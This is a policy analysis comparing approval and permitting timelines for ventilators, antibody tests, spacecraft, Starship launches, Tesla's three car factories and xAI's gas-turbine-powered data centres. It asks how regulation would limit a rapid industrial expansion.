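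The health secretary made the determination for Covid on 4 February 2020 but didn't issue a declaration covering ventilators until 24 March, seven weeks later. The FDA sent manufacturers a letter the same day that set the same safety, performance and labelling criteria for all ventilators (FDA 2020). A maker could email its evidence, and the FDA added the machine to a list after confirming that it met the criteria. The FDA waived its rules on manufacturing quality and factory registration. Makers still had to report injuries and malfunctions, keep records of where the machines went, and state in their advertising that the FDA had not cleared or approved them.

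This greatly increased the number of devices the agency could approve. FDA's *Ventilators and Ventilator Accessories EUAs* has 39 entries dated between 25 March and 30 April 2020, slightly more than one a day. Many were for devices from established manufacturers, whose existing machines were probably easy to check, but one was for a device from the rocket company Virgin Orbit. Two days before the letter, the FDA had also relaxed its rules on modifying ventilators it had already cleared, according to National Law Review's *FDA Eases Device Modification Rules to Expand Availability of Ventilators* (2020).

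### NASA's ventilator

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), who normally build spacecraft, designed a ventilator called VITAL. They chose parts that other ventilators didn't use, to avoid worsening the shortage of those machines. According to AIAA's *NASA’s JPL Designs Ventilators Amid COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the team built the first of two prototypes within 35 days of one engineer explaining the concept to colleagues, and it was in New York for testing two days later. NASA dates the successful test to 21 April. The FDA authorized the machine on 30 April, about six and a half weeks after the engineer explained the concept.

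The FDA authorized a second version even faster. This version had its own compressor, for hospitals that lack a supply of pressurized air. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested it on 28 May, and the authorization came on 1 June.

JPL's *NASA Develops COVID-19 Prototype Ventilator in 37 Days* describes emergency authorization as taking "just days rather than years". The FDA's review of a ventilator alone would rarely take years, so the comparison is fairer if it includes the testing and factory preparation that normally come first. The emergency rules also shortened much of that work.

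JPL offered the design free of charge. About 100 manufacturers had asked for a licence by late May, and the laboratory initially chose eight in the US (JPL, *Eight US Manufacturers Selected to Make NASA COVID-19 Ventilator* (2020)). It is unclear how many machines they built. By the summer the US no longer faced the shortage that had justified the project. Doctors had learned to treat many patients with oxygen and careful positioning instead of ventilators, and larger companies were already filling the national stockpile.

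### 30,000 ventilators from a car-electronics plant

General Motors (GM) got further by copying an existing machine. On 20 March 2020 it began working with Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle whose ventilator the FDA had cleared several years earlier. Workers started at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 31 March. The FDA authorized a simplified version, the V+Pro, on 7 April, 18 days after the partnership began.

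The next day, the government announced its $489.4 million contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators, with 6,132 due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August (CollisionWeek, *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators*, 2020). It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. The government can also use the act to make suppliers sell parts to the manufacturer (Michigan Public, 2020). The act doesn't waive safety rules, so GM still needed the FDA's authorization.

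GM and Ventec finished their order for 30,000 ventilators in 154 days, according to Inside INdiana Business' *GM, Ventec Complete Order for 30K Ventilators*. They made almost 200 machines a day, at about $16,300 each. Ford, working with General Electric, made another 50,000 of a much simpler type for $336 million, or about $6,700 each. The original deadline was 13 July, according to AHA's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE*, but Ford didn't finish until around the end of August.

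Approval did not delay production. GM received its authorization before its contract and spent nearly all the remaining time on parts, workers and assembly. An ordinary review of several months could have ended after the last ventilator left the factory.

The government ordered more than 180,000 ventilators from all its suppliers that spring. By the end of August it had around 120,000 in its stockpile and began cancelling orders. It gave more than 8,000 to other countries. Most of the rest seem to have stayed in storage, so the programme is good evidence of how fast factories can start production but provides little evidence of how safe the ventilators were. A defect that appears once in 10,000 hours of use could easily go unnoticed in machines that were rarely used.

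The FDA had warned hospitals from the start, in its *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), that requirements for alarms and patient monitoring were weaker and that staff might not know the new technology. Many intensive-care doctors also considered the simplest machines inadequate for severe Covid, which damages the lungs in ways that need finely adjusted pressure.

The most serious recall I would connect with the list came from Philips. In 2021 the company recalled millions of breathing devices because foam inside them could break down and send particles or gases into a patient's airway. They included the E30 ventilator, which the FDA had authorized through the emergency route on 8 April 2020. But most of the recalled devices had the same foam and had gone through normal clearance, so both routes missed the fault.

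### Antibody tests sold without review

The FDA was much less careful with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020 it said companies could sell them without an emergency authorization if they checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and labelled them properly. This was closer to self-certification, because nobody at the FDA had to confirm the results of those checks before a sale.

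Well over a hundred tests reached the market within weeks. Some were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. The FDA reversed its policy on 4 May, seven weeks after issuing it, and gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for an authorization. Their tests also had to meet minimum levels of accuracy. The FDA later removed many tests from its list, blocked some imports and sent warning letters. In 2021, senior FDA officials wrote that, with hindsight, they would not have let companies sell the tests without review.

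Accuracy mattered so much because few people had yet had Covid. Suppose 500 people in a population of 10,000 have had the disease. A test at roughly the FDA's new minimum standards would detect 90% of past infections and wrongly give a positive result to 5% of everyone else, producing 450 correct positives and 475 false ones. With a worse test, a nurse could easily have concluded that she was immune when she wasn't.

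The FDA could reverse itself quickly because it had only promised not to enforce the rules, which no law required it to keep doing. A test maker could lose its market, but a company that had built a billion-dollar factory on a similar promise would risk much more. Investors in an industrial explosion would therefore probably want a firmer guarantee, particularly because faults in new machines would be most likely to appear in the first few months.

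### Passengers who fly at their own risk

Spaceflight companies have had firmer protection since December 2004, when the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act limited the FAA's power to regulate the safety of people on board. The act passed less than three months after the privately built SpaceShipOne won a $10 million prize for reaching space twice in two weeks. The FAA licenses launches to protect the public, property, national security and foreign policy. Apart from some basic requirements, such as crew training, it may restrict a feature of a spacecraft's design or operation to protect the occupants only after that feature has killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed flight or contributed to a very dangerous incident.

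Passengers must give informed consent instead. The company has to tell them in writing about the known risks, the vehicle's safety record, and the fact that the US government has not certified it as safe for carrying people. They then sign a statement that they understand this and are flying voluntarily. Someone boarding a Boeing 737 doesn't sign such a form, because the FAA has already certified the aircraft.

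Congress called for rules to develop along with the industry and set the restriction to end in December 2012. It then moved the date to October 2015 and later to October 2023. After several short extensions, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 moved it to 1 January 2028. Supporters call the restriction a learning period because they think detailed rules written too early would lock in poor designs. The FAA has asked a committee of industry experts to help prepare for eventual rules.

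The arrangement continued after a fatal accident. On 31 October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that a larger aircraft carries up and releases, broke apart over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot and badly injuring the pilot. Federal investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, and that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the vehicle against a single human mistake.

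Investigators also criticised the FAA for waiving part of the required analysis of human and software errors without properly checking whether the builder's other precautions were enough. They blamed pressure to decide within 120 days and an unclear boundary between protecting the public and ensuring the flight succeeded. That boundary is difficult to draw because the same fault can kill the crew and drop wreckage on a town.

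The accident gave the FAA grounds to regulate the tail mechanism, but the agency does not appear to have issued such a rule. Virgin Galactic added a lock that stopped pilots from releasing the tail too soon. Thirteen months after the crash, Congress extended the restriction on the FAA by another eight years. The response to Three Mile Island was very different, even though that accident caused no detectable harm to anyone. The difference is probably because the people at risk in the rocket plane were test pilots, while the people near the reactor had not volunteered.

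Virgin Galactic announced commercial passenger flights for the late 2000s but didn't begin them until June 2023. The engineering took more than a decade longer than planned, and product certification caused almost none of that delay, because no regulator had to approve the safety of the cabin. Even with the exemption, customers can still refuse an unproven vehicle. NASA set its own safety standards for the SpaceX capsule that carries its astronauts, and certified it in 2020 before regular missions began.

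### Starship's licences and environmental reviews

The exemption covers only the people on board, so it did not help SpaceX with the early flights of Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, because they carried nobody. Each flight still needed permission under an FAA launch licence.

The FAA examines whether a launch conflicts with national security or foreign policy, what the rocket carries, whether the company can pay for damage, and how much danger the flight poses to people outside it. The expected number of casualties among the public can't exceed one per 10,000 launches. An environmental review covers effects such as noise, harm to wildlife and beach closures. By law the FAA has 180 days to decide on a complete application, but environmental work can delay the application itself.

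The first review for Starship's site in Texas was due to finish in December 2021 but ended in June 2022, with more than 75 conditions. This delay of over five months probably set back the first flight by less than that, because SpaceX did not fire the booster's engines together on the pad until February 2023. The FAA granted the licence on 14 April, and Starship flew six days later. The launch threw concrete from the pad across the surrounding area, and the rocket blew up after about four minutes.

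Approvals caused clearer delays after that.

| Flight | SpaceX says it was ready | Licence or approval | Launch | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Early September 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 18 November 2023 | About 10 weeks |
| Fifth | Early August 2024 | 12 October 2024 | 13 October 2024 | About 10 weeks |

Before the second flight, the FAA required 63 corrective actions, and federal wildlife officials reviewed a new system that sprayed water under the engines. Before the fifth flight, SpaceX planned to catch the returning booster at the launch tower, which changed the flight's noise and its risks to the public. The FAA attributed the wait to these changes, while SpaceX complained that officials were studying trivial environmental questions. According to the company's dates, finished rockets spent about four and a half of the 18 months between the first and fifth flights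 waiting for approval.

Those waits matter more for Starship than they would for a mature product, because SpaceX uses the results of each flight to improve the next rocket. Its engineers could still build and test hardware on the ground while they waited, so the programme lost less than the full four and a half months.

The environmental review also limited how often SpaceX could launch Starship from Texas. The limit was five launches a year until May 2025, when the FAA raised it to 25. That was enough for the test programme, but an industry doubling its launches every year would use up a fivefold increase in a little over two years. Any launches beyond the limit would need other sites, however many rockets SpaceX built.

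Regulators have since come under pressure to move faster. In February 2025 the FAA cleared Starship's eighth flight before the investigation into the seventh had finished, even though the seventh had scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands and forced airliners to change course. The eighth flight also broke up. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the transportation secretary to remove or speed up environmental reviews for launches, where the law allowed.

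### How the two routes compare

| | Emergency authorization of ventilators | Exemption for people aboard spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared threat to health or security, and too few approved products | None; Congress wanted the industry to develop |
| Duration | Until the health secretary ends the declaration | Until a date that Congress sets and can extend |
| Approval still needed | FDA check against published criteria | Launch licence and environmental review |
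| Who bears the risk | Patients, with little right to sue | Crew and passengers, who consent in writing |
| Volume production | Allowed; GM and Ford made 80,000 | Allowed, though licences and site reviews can limit flights |

Emergency authorizations can last for years. The general public health emergency for Covid expired in May 2023, but the ventilator authorizations rested on a separate declaration. They remain valid until 26 December 2026, six years and nine months after the FDA issued the first of them, according to the agency's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. An industry that doubled every year would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The health secretary gave 180 days' notice of the end date. A maker that has filed for normal clearance by then can generally keep selling while the FDA decides.

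The law requires the FDA, where practicable, to make sure patients know they can refuse an unapproved product. That right is of little use to someone who arrives at hospital unable to breathe. A space tourist has far more time to consider the risk before accepting it, and probably has a lawyer's advice. A 2005 law also protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over emergency products unless they committed wilful misconduct.

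Neither arrangement would transfer easily to a reactor or a large aircraft. Reactor and aircraft failures can kill people other than patients or passengers, and the spacecraft law does not reduce the FAA's power to protect such people.

### Whether growth could count as an emergency

Faster growth would not meet the test in section 564. All four grounds concern attacks, diseases or threats to the armed forces, and the section covers only drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. Even a cure for obesity would have trouble qualifying, because a public health emergency under this section must involve a dangerous agent or a disease linked to one. One of Dourado's readers had expected such a cure to make the FDA change its rules.

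Officials can interpret these categories very broadly. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) used the military ground to permit emergency authorization of painkillers for soldiers, treating firearms, projectiles and explosives as threatening "agents". The law also leaves these decisions to the agencies' discretion, so courts have little room to overrule them. But the terms "drug" and "device" in a medical statute can't be interpreted to include a power station.

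Aviation law has no close equivalent of section 564, but the FAA has a more flexible general power to grant exemptions from its safety rules, including certification requirements, if it finds that this is in the public interest. Economic benefits can count towards that finding, and no emergency is necessary. Applicants normally have to show that safety won't suffer, so the power is hard to use for an unproven airliner and easier to use for small machines. A 2012 law let the transportation secretary waive airworthiness certificates for some drones, and under it the FAA had allowed more than 5,000 operators to fly commercially by the time it issued general rules in 2016.

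Nuclear law is stricter. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the NRC can order a licensed plant to operate, but this power doesn't cover reactors that were never licensed. The NRC can also grant exemptions from its own regulations where there is no undue risk, but it can't waive the licence requirement itself, which comes from Congress. The Department of Energy can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence only if they count as its own.

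There is one precedent for relaxing reactor licensing because of an electricity shortage. In 1972, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling had halted licensing, Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission grant temporary operating licences to reactors whose output was needed to keep the power supply reliable. The provision applied to plants that were built or nearly built, and it let them start before hearings had finished. It expired in 1973, and Congress briefly revived a similar one in 1983.

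A president could still declare a national emergency over energy or competition with China. Trump declared one over energy in January 2025 and told agencies to use their emergency permitting powers. But such a declaration only activates powers Congress has written into other laws, and none of those powers replaces a reactor licence or an airliner's type certificate. A military rationale would allow more, because the armed forces can already operate aircraft without civil certificates and reactors without NRC licences.

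The surest way around approval for privately owned hardware is a new law that exempts the industry because lawmakers want it to grow, like the one Congress passed for spacecraft. Such a law doesn't require an emergency. Congress passed the 2004 act when commercial human spaceflight consisted of a few test flights, and the companies have kept their exemption for more than two decades. Exempting reactors in the same way would mean asking people who live near them to accept a risk that, with spacecraft, only astronauts and tourists have had to accept so far.

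## Tesla's factories in Shanghai, Brandenburg and Texas

Between 2018 and 2022, Tesla built three large car factories under very different permit systems. In Shanghai, it handed over the first cars about 17 months after signing an agreement with the city. In Texas, it did so just over 20 months after announcing the site, and in Brandenburg, the German state that surrounds Berlin, 28 months after. The main German approval took 26 months, but Tesla built most of the plant while it waited, so the wait probably delayed the first German cars by only two to five months.

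### The three timelines

Most of the Shanghai dates come from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*, and the month of the land deal comes from Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). For Brandenburg, the date of the land contract comes from *Tesla-Kaufvertrag notariell beurkundet* (2020) and most of the other dates from *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik* (2022), both published by the state premier's office (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg). Texas is less well documented because no single authority approved the whole plant.

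| | Shanghai | Brandenburg | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or announcement | July 2018 | November 2019 | July 2020 |
| Land | October 2018 | January 2020 | Summer 2020 |
| First permit | By early January 2019 | February 2020, for tree-felling | Summer 2020, for site work |
| Start of construction | 7 January 2019 | Spring 2020 | July 2020 |
| Final approval | October 2019, to make cars | 4 March 2022, for the whole plant | No single approval |
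| First production | Late 2019 | March 2022, after test cars in late 2021 | Late 2021 |
| First cars handed over | December 2019, to employees | 22 March 2022 | April 2022 |
| Construction to first handover | 12 months | 22 to 24 months | 20 months |

The last row is the fairest comparison because companies choose when to announce a site. In Texas, Tesla announced its site only after local officials had voted on tax breaks.

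### How the German approval works

A large factory in Germany needs approval under the Federal Immission Control Act, a law on pollution, noise and industrial accidents. The approval includes the building permit and most other consents, so the applicant gets one large decision.

1. The applicant submits its plans with expert reports on matters such as air pollution, fire and wildlife.
2. The state environment office asks other authorities for their opinions and puts the documents on public display.
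3. Anyone may object in writing, and the office normally holds a hearing on the objections.
4. The office approves the plant, usually with conditions, or refuses it.

If the applicant makes major changes to its plans, the office may have to repeat the public stage, as it did twice for Tesla's site in Grünheide. According to MLUK Brandenburg's *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022), an announcement from the state environment ministry, the procedure opened on 3 January 2020 and Tesla changed its plans several times. In autumn 2020 officials, Tesla and residents spent more than a week discussing 414 objections. Tesla later added a battery-cell plant, and by the end of the third public round in November 2021 the office had 813 objections to consider.

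Tesla submitted its last documents in December 2021, and the office approved the factory on 4 March 2022, so the final review took no more than about three of the 26 months. The decision was 536 pages long and imposed more than 400 conditions, including 113 on air pollution and 96 on drinking water, waste water and rainwater. The complete file filled 66 binders.

Tesla blamed Germany's approval system for delays to its Brandenburg factory. In April 2021 it sent an unsolicited opinion, *Amicus Curiae Brief zum Verfahren OVG 11 A 22/21* (2021), to a German court hearing a climate case brought by an environmental group. Tesla complained that 16 months after applying for approval, it still had no date for a decision. It said that more than 20 authorities were involved, that the procedure moved only as fast as the slowest of them, and that it had learned by trial and error which documents they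 wanted. It also objected that a change that reduced a plant's total environmental impact could still trigger a full examination if it made any single effect worse.

That last complaint matters for a fast-growing industry, whose engineers would want to change the machines inside a factory during its construction. But the premier's office says the procedure took longer because Tesla included a battery-cell plant, which is a major addition with its own chemical hazards.

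### Building at one's own risk

Section 8a of the same act lets a company start work before the final decision if the authority expects to approve the project and there is a good reason for starting early. The company must promise to pay for any damage and to restore the site if the authority rejects the project.

Tesla obtained 19 of these provisional permits, the first for felling trees. By July 2020 the state's task force was discussing an application for foundations and the building shell, according to briefing notes published by the freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat (2020). Later permits let Tesla install machinery and test it by making up to 2,000 car bodies, though it could not sell the test cars. In December 2020 the environment office suspended two permits until Tesla lodged a deposit of €100 million (JURIST, *German court bars Tesla from clearing trees*, 2020).

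If Tesla had waited 26 months for approval and then built for 20 months, as it did in Texas, it would have produced its first German cars almost four years after the approval procedure opened. Building at its own risk before approval therefore saved up to 20 months. The actual saving was probably smaller, because Tesla might have changed its plans less and got approval sooner if it had needed to finish them first.

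Tesla argued in its court brief that few other companies could afford such a gamble. In an industrial explosion, though, the gamble would be much more attractive. Suppose a factory costs €1 billion and produces €1 billion of new machinery a year. Starting 20 months early gains about €1.7 billion of output, ignoring running costs. If the authority refuses the plant, the owner loses the €1 billion and might spend another €200 million on demolition. On average, starting early is profitable unless the chance of refusal is above 58%, and the authority isn't supposed to issue a provisional permit when refusal is anywhere near that likely.

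Under this arrangement, an authority may find it hard to refuse a factory that already exists. Environmental groups ran into this problem in June 2021, when they challenged the permit for machine tests. Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2021), the local administrative court, found that the case raised many complex questions, including about industrial accidents, and said it could not tell which side would win. It let the tests continue because they were brief and supervised. It also noted that the groups had not challenged earlier permits until much of the plant was standing.

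Still, the 400 conditions suggest that the final review was more than a formality. Tesla had to meet several of them, such as taking fire precautions and installing instruments to measure emissions, before it could start production. The provisional permits made eventual approval likely, but left the office a lot of control over how the plant would run.

### Trees, reptiles and water

Courts stopped work twice in disputes over trees. On Saturday 15 February 2020, a higher court halted felling while it considered an environmental group's appeal, according to DW's *Berlin court stops Tesla forest clearance* (2020). The court let the work resume the following Thursday.

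The second dispute began after the environment office gave Tesla permission at the end of November 2020 to clear another 83 hectares. Two conservation groups argued that felling could kill protected snakes and lizards hibernating on the site. The local court rejected their case on 10 December. It accepted Tesla's measures to relocate the animals and noted that the trees were a commercial plantation on land already zoned for industry (Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2020)). The higher court stopped the felling again, then on 18 December narrowed the ban to the edges of the site, as DW's *Conservationists, Tesla each score partial win over site* (2020) reports.

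Together the two stoppages lasted a little over two weeks, and in December builders could keep working on land they had already cleared. Tesla probably saved far more time because of the zoning than it lost to the lawsuits. A company that chose ordinary forest or farmland would first have to persuade the municipality to rezone it and go through another round of public consultation.

The water case was potentially more serious. On the day the factory got its approval, the local court ruled that a permit for the regional waterworks to pump more groundwater was unlawful. Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder)'s *Urteil im Verfahren über Klage gegen die wasserrechtliche Bewilligung* (2022) explains that the waterworks had raised the amount in its application after the public display in 2018, and nobody had consulted the public again. The judges did not object to the amount and said the authorities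 could correct the mistake. Tesla opened the factory 18 days later, so the ruling did not delay the first cars. But the factory depended on the waterworks' permit, and a growing industry would depend on many permits held by others for water, roads and power.

### Permits in Shanghai and Texas

Shanghai reorganised its approvals for industrial buildings in 2018, the year Tesla signed its agreement. Builders could apply for construction permits in stages and start on the foundations before engineers had finished designing the rest of the building. Officials could also inspect and accept completed buildings one at a time. They accepted the first parts of Tesla's plant in August 2019, while other parts were still under construction. In October the national industry ministry added Tesla to its list of approved carmakers.

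Shanghai's staged permits, like Germany's provisional ones, let Tesla start building before the whole project was approved, but with less risk. A Shanghai permit for foundations was final, whereas in Germany Tesla might in theory have had to dig them up again. Shanghai had also set the land aside in an industrial district, and no court cases like those in Germany interrupted the work. City officials celebrate the result as "Tesla Speed", so their accounts are better evidence for the dates than for how carefully anyone checked the plans.

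Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which assembles large batteries for power grids, was also built quickly, taking nine months from groundbreaking in May 2024 to the start of operations (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025)). It is much simpler than the first plant and cost about $200 million.

In Texas, Tesla chose a former gravel quarry outside the Austin city limits. Texas counties have no general power to zone land, and the state has no general law requiring an environmental impact study for a private factory. Tesla still needed permits for site work, drainage, air emissions and waste water. For many common kinds of equipment, Texas publishes conditions in advance. A company that meets them can register instead of waiting for an individual review, so parts of a site permit are close to self-certified.

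In Texas, Tesla had to wait for approval of the car itself. It began building Model Ys there in late 2021 but could not deliver them until it had "final certification" for a new version with a different battery pack, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Model Y production started at Gigafactory Texas* (2022). Tesla probably also spent some of the months before deliveries began in April 2022 getting the new production line to work. As a result, the Texas plant, which had the fewest site rules, delivered its first cars about two weeks after the German one.

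### How much of the difference was waiting

Tesla's records allow a rough split between waiting and construction for Brandenburg, which Denain and Rivière's figures do not.

- About six weeks passed between the opening of the procedure and the first felling permit. Tesla spent part of that time buying the land, and crews were still clearing unexploded bombs from the Second World War.
- The court stoppages added a little over two weeks, at most.
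- At the end, a largely finished factory may have waited up to three months for the final approval.

The last item is the least certain. In January 2022 Tesla told investors that it had begun production at both new plants in the previous quarter, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet, although in Brandenburg the law allowed only tests. If the German plant was ready in December, it lost three months. But Tesla later wrote to the environment office that its machine tests had lasted until 18 March, and that regular production would not have been possible at the start of March (Tesla's *Übersendung des Abschlussberichts Anlagenprüfungen* (2022)). In that case the plant lost almost nothing. Tesla wrote the letter to prove that it had not started production illegally, so it had a reason to make the plant sound unready.

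Altogether this comes to between two and five months. The estimate leaves out any slowdown from dividing the work among 19 permits, which must have made it harder to schedule builders. It also leaves out improvements that Tesla didn't make because changing the plans would have delayed approval.

Tesla's progress tables listed the Texas and Brandenburg plants as under construction in October 2021 (InsideEVs (2021)) and as testing equipment the following January (InsideEVs (2022)). Brandenburg had started a few months earlier, so it was somewhat slower, but by much less than a 26-month approval might suggest. Texas did not need German approval, yet it took eight months longer than Shanghai to go from groundbreaking to first deliveries. Something other than the approval must therefore explain most of Shanghai's lead over Brandenburg.

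Several differences may explain why the Shanghai factory was built faster. Crews there worked around the clock, and labour was cheaper and more plentiful. Its first cars were Model 3s, which Tesla already made in California, whereas the other two plants used new methods for casting large parts of the car's body. The Shanghai factory was also finished just before the pandemic, while the others were built during it. Tesla (2021) told investors in October 2021 that chip shortages, congested ports and power cuts were keeping its existing factories from running at full speed. Suppliers of machinery for new plants had similar problems.

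The German battery plant makes permits look even less important. It was approved in March 2022 along with the rest of the factory, when it was still a shell, according to Battery-News' *Tesla erhält Genehmigungsbescheid*. In July 2026, Staatskanzlei Brandenburg was still describing full battery production as a future step, so Tesla had left the permission unused for more than four years, longer than it had taken to get it. The company had moved its priorities to the United States after Congress introduced generous subsidies for batteries made there.

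Comparing plants built by one company removes some differences in management and design, but three plants are too few to separate the effect of permits from other influences on the timetables. Tesla was also an unusual applicant, because it had the money to build on provisional permits and all three governments badly wanted the factory. The comparison leaves out projects that companies abandoned because of the expected wait, so permits could affect investment more than they affected these timetables.

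### A check from chip factories

Semiconductor plants also take longer to build in the United States than in Asia. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs*, a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares hundreds of plants built since 1990. The average time from the start of construction to production was about 650 days in Taiwan and 740 in the United States. The American average rose to about 920 days in the 2010s. More recent figures from Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, are 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States.

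VerWey blames American permit rules for much of the problem. But his figures count from the start of construction, so they exclude any wait for permission to break ground. The gap in those figures must come from permits needed later in the project or from slower building.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has also faced delays in Arizona. In 2023 it postponed production there because it lacked workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, later complained that every step needed a permit, and that even after the permit arrived, the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He had an interest in blaming local conditions, but his account fits Tesla's experience.

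### What German timetables would do to the growth loop

A plant that takes two years to build, like the one in Brandenburg, counts as a one-year lag in Binder's model. If all structures took that long, the economy would double in about 14 months instead of under 11. Building at that pace would slow an industrial explosion, but growth would still be far faster than today's, as long as every factory could start on provisional permits as Tesla's did.

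That condition is hard to meet. The state premier's task force for the Brandenburg factory met 26 times before the approval. Brandenburg's environment minister said his office had in effect approved a whole industrial area, with several large plants, in a comparatively short time. The process was already under pressure by January 2021, when the premier's briefing notes for a meeting with Tesla advised him to say that thoroughness now came before speed (FragDenStaat, 2021).

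Despite experience with the site, the next application took 19 months to produce a first partial permit. Tesla applied to expand the factory on 15 March 2023 (Tesla's *Ergebnisse 2. Vollständigkeitsprüfung* (2023)) and received the permit on 15 October 2024 (Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg's *Genehmigungsbescheid* (2024)). The wait probably did Tesla little harm, because demand for its cars had weakened. In an industry that doubled every year, the same office would have had about three times as many factories to deal with by then.

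## Gas turbines in Memphis, and site permits as the limit on building

In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into one of the world's largest AI data centres in about four months. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them for about a year without an air permit. It then did much the same on a larger scale across the state line in Mississippi. Any company could lawfully buy the chips and turbines, but at the start of December 2026 a federal court was still considering whether xAI could run the turbines at those places without permission.

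### The first data centre

xAI announced the project in June 2024 and named its computer Colossus. By the company's account, it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. The building was a former Electrolux appliance factory, so xAI didn't have to put up walls or get land rezoned.

Electricity was harder to get. The factory's existing connection supplied about 8 megawatts, but 100,000 chips with their cooling need roughly 150. In November 2024, TVA, the federal utility behind the Clinch River reactor, agreed to supply 150 megawatts, but the new substation didn't open until May 2025.

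In August 2024, environmental campaigners told the Shelby County Health Department that xAI had installed nearly 20 gas turbines, with a total capacity of about 100 megawatts, and had apparently applied for no air permits (*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits*, 2024). The number of turbines later reached as many as 35. xAI did not apply for a permit until the winter, six months after it began running the turbines, as Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*.

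Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025). On 2 July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines. According to the Tri-State Defender, they had to have selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, into nitrogen and water. Images showed 24 turbines on the site at the time (Belanger, 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed against the permit two weeks later.

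The application took about six months. If xAI had applied when it announced the project and the county had worked at the same pace, the turbines could have started around December 2024. That would have delayed Colossus by about five months, but xAI would still have had its power well before the substation opened.

### The power plant in Mississippi

xAI bought a building in Memphis for a second data centre, Colossus 2, in March 2025. It put the power plant just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state's environmental regulator was remarkably quick. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) gives the dates. An xAI vice-president described the company's plans to the regulator on 25 July 2025, and the regulator replied on 29 July. The first three turbines were on site by 1 August.

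The regulator considered the turbines exempt from permits because they were mobile, each sitting on a trailer, and temporary, each staying for less than 12 months. By the end of October there were 18. In December xAI's consultants told the regulator that the total would reach 27, and by July 2026 the regulator counted 69, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, more than enough for a million homes.

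Meanwhile xAI applied to build a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines, which Mississippi approved on 10 March 2026. The regulator said the application met every legal and technical requirement, though hundreds of residents had attended public hearings and all of them had opposed it, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). Opponents also complained that the decision came just three weeks after public comments closed, and cited internal documents as evidence that officials were under pressure to hurry (El Cronista's *Elon Musk creó un nuevo plan para ser el dueño absoluto*). The state's permit board upheld the permit in November after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

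| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site announced or bought | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| First turbines on site | Summer 2024 | August 2025 |
| Computing began | Summer 2024 | January 2026 |
| Air permit for permanent turbines | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Large grid connection | May 2025 | By 1 December 2026 |

Waiting for the March permit before installing any turbines would have set the Southaven plant back about seven months. If everything else had gone at the same speed, Colossus 2 would have opened around August 2026. Waiting for the grid would have taken until almost the end of the year. Musk says the new connection will provide nearly a gigawatt, but TVA hasn't confirmed this, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). In both cases, waiting for the grid would have taken longer than waiting for the air permit,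 and xAI avoided both delays by running turbines without a permit.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

The Clean Air Act requires major sources of pollution to get a permit before construction, and this plant counts as one if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides. To get a permit, a developer must use computer models to show that the plant won't push local air pollution above federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls.

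According to the complaint, xAI had fitted or was fitting catalytic controls to the 14 smallest turbines. The other 13, which made up 63% of the capacity, had only water injection, which reduces nitrogen oxide by cooling the flame. The permit requirement therefore affected the equipment as well as the schedule.

Mississippi exempts mobile sources, which normally means machines such as cars, trains and construction equipment. But federal turbine standards count a machine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. In January 2026 the EPA made clear that turbines like these need permits before they run. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Southaven turbines were not mobile sources and let the NAACP's lawsuit continue. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its opinion, but said the court didn't have to follow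 that opinion, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

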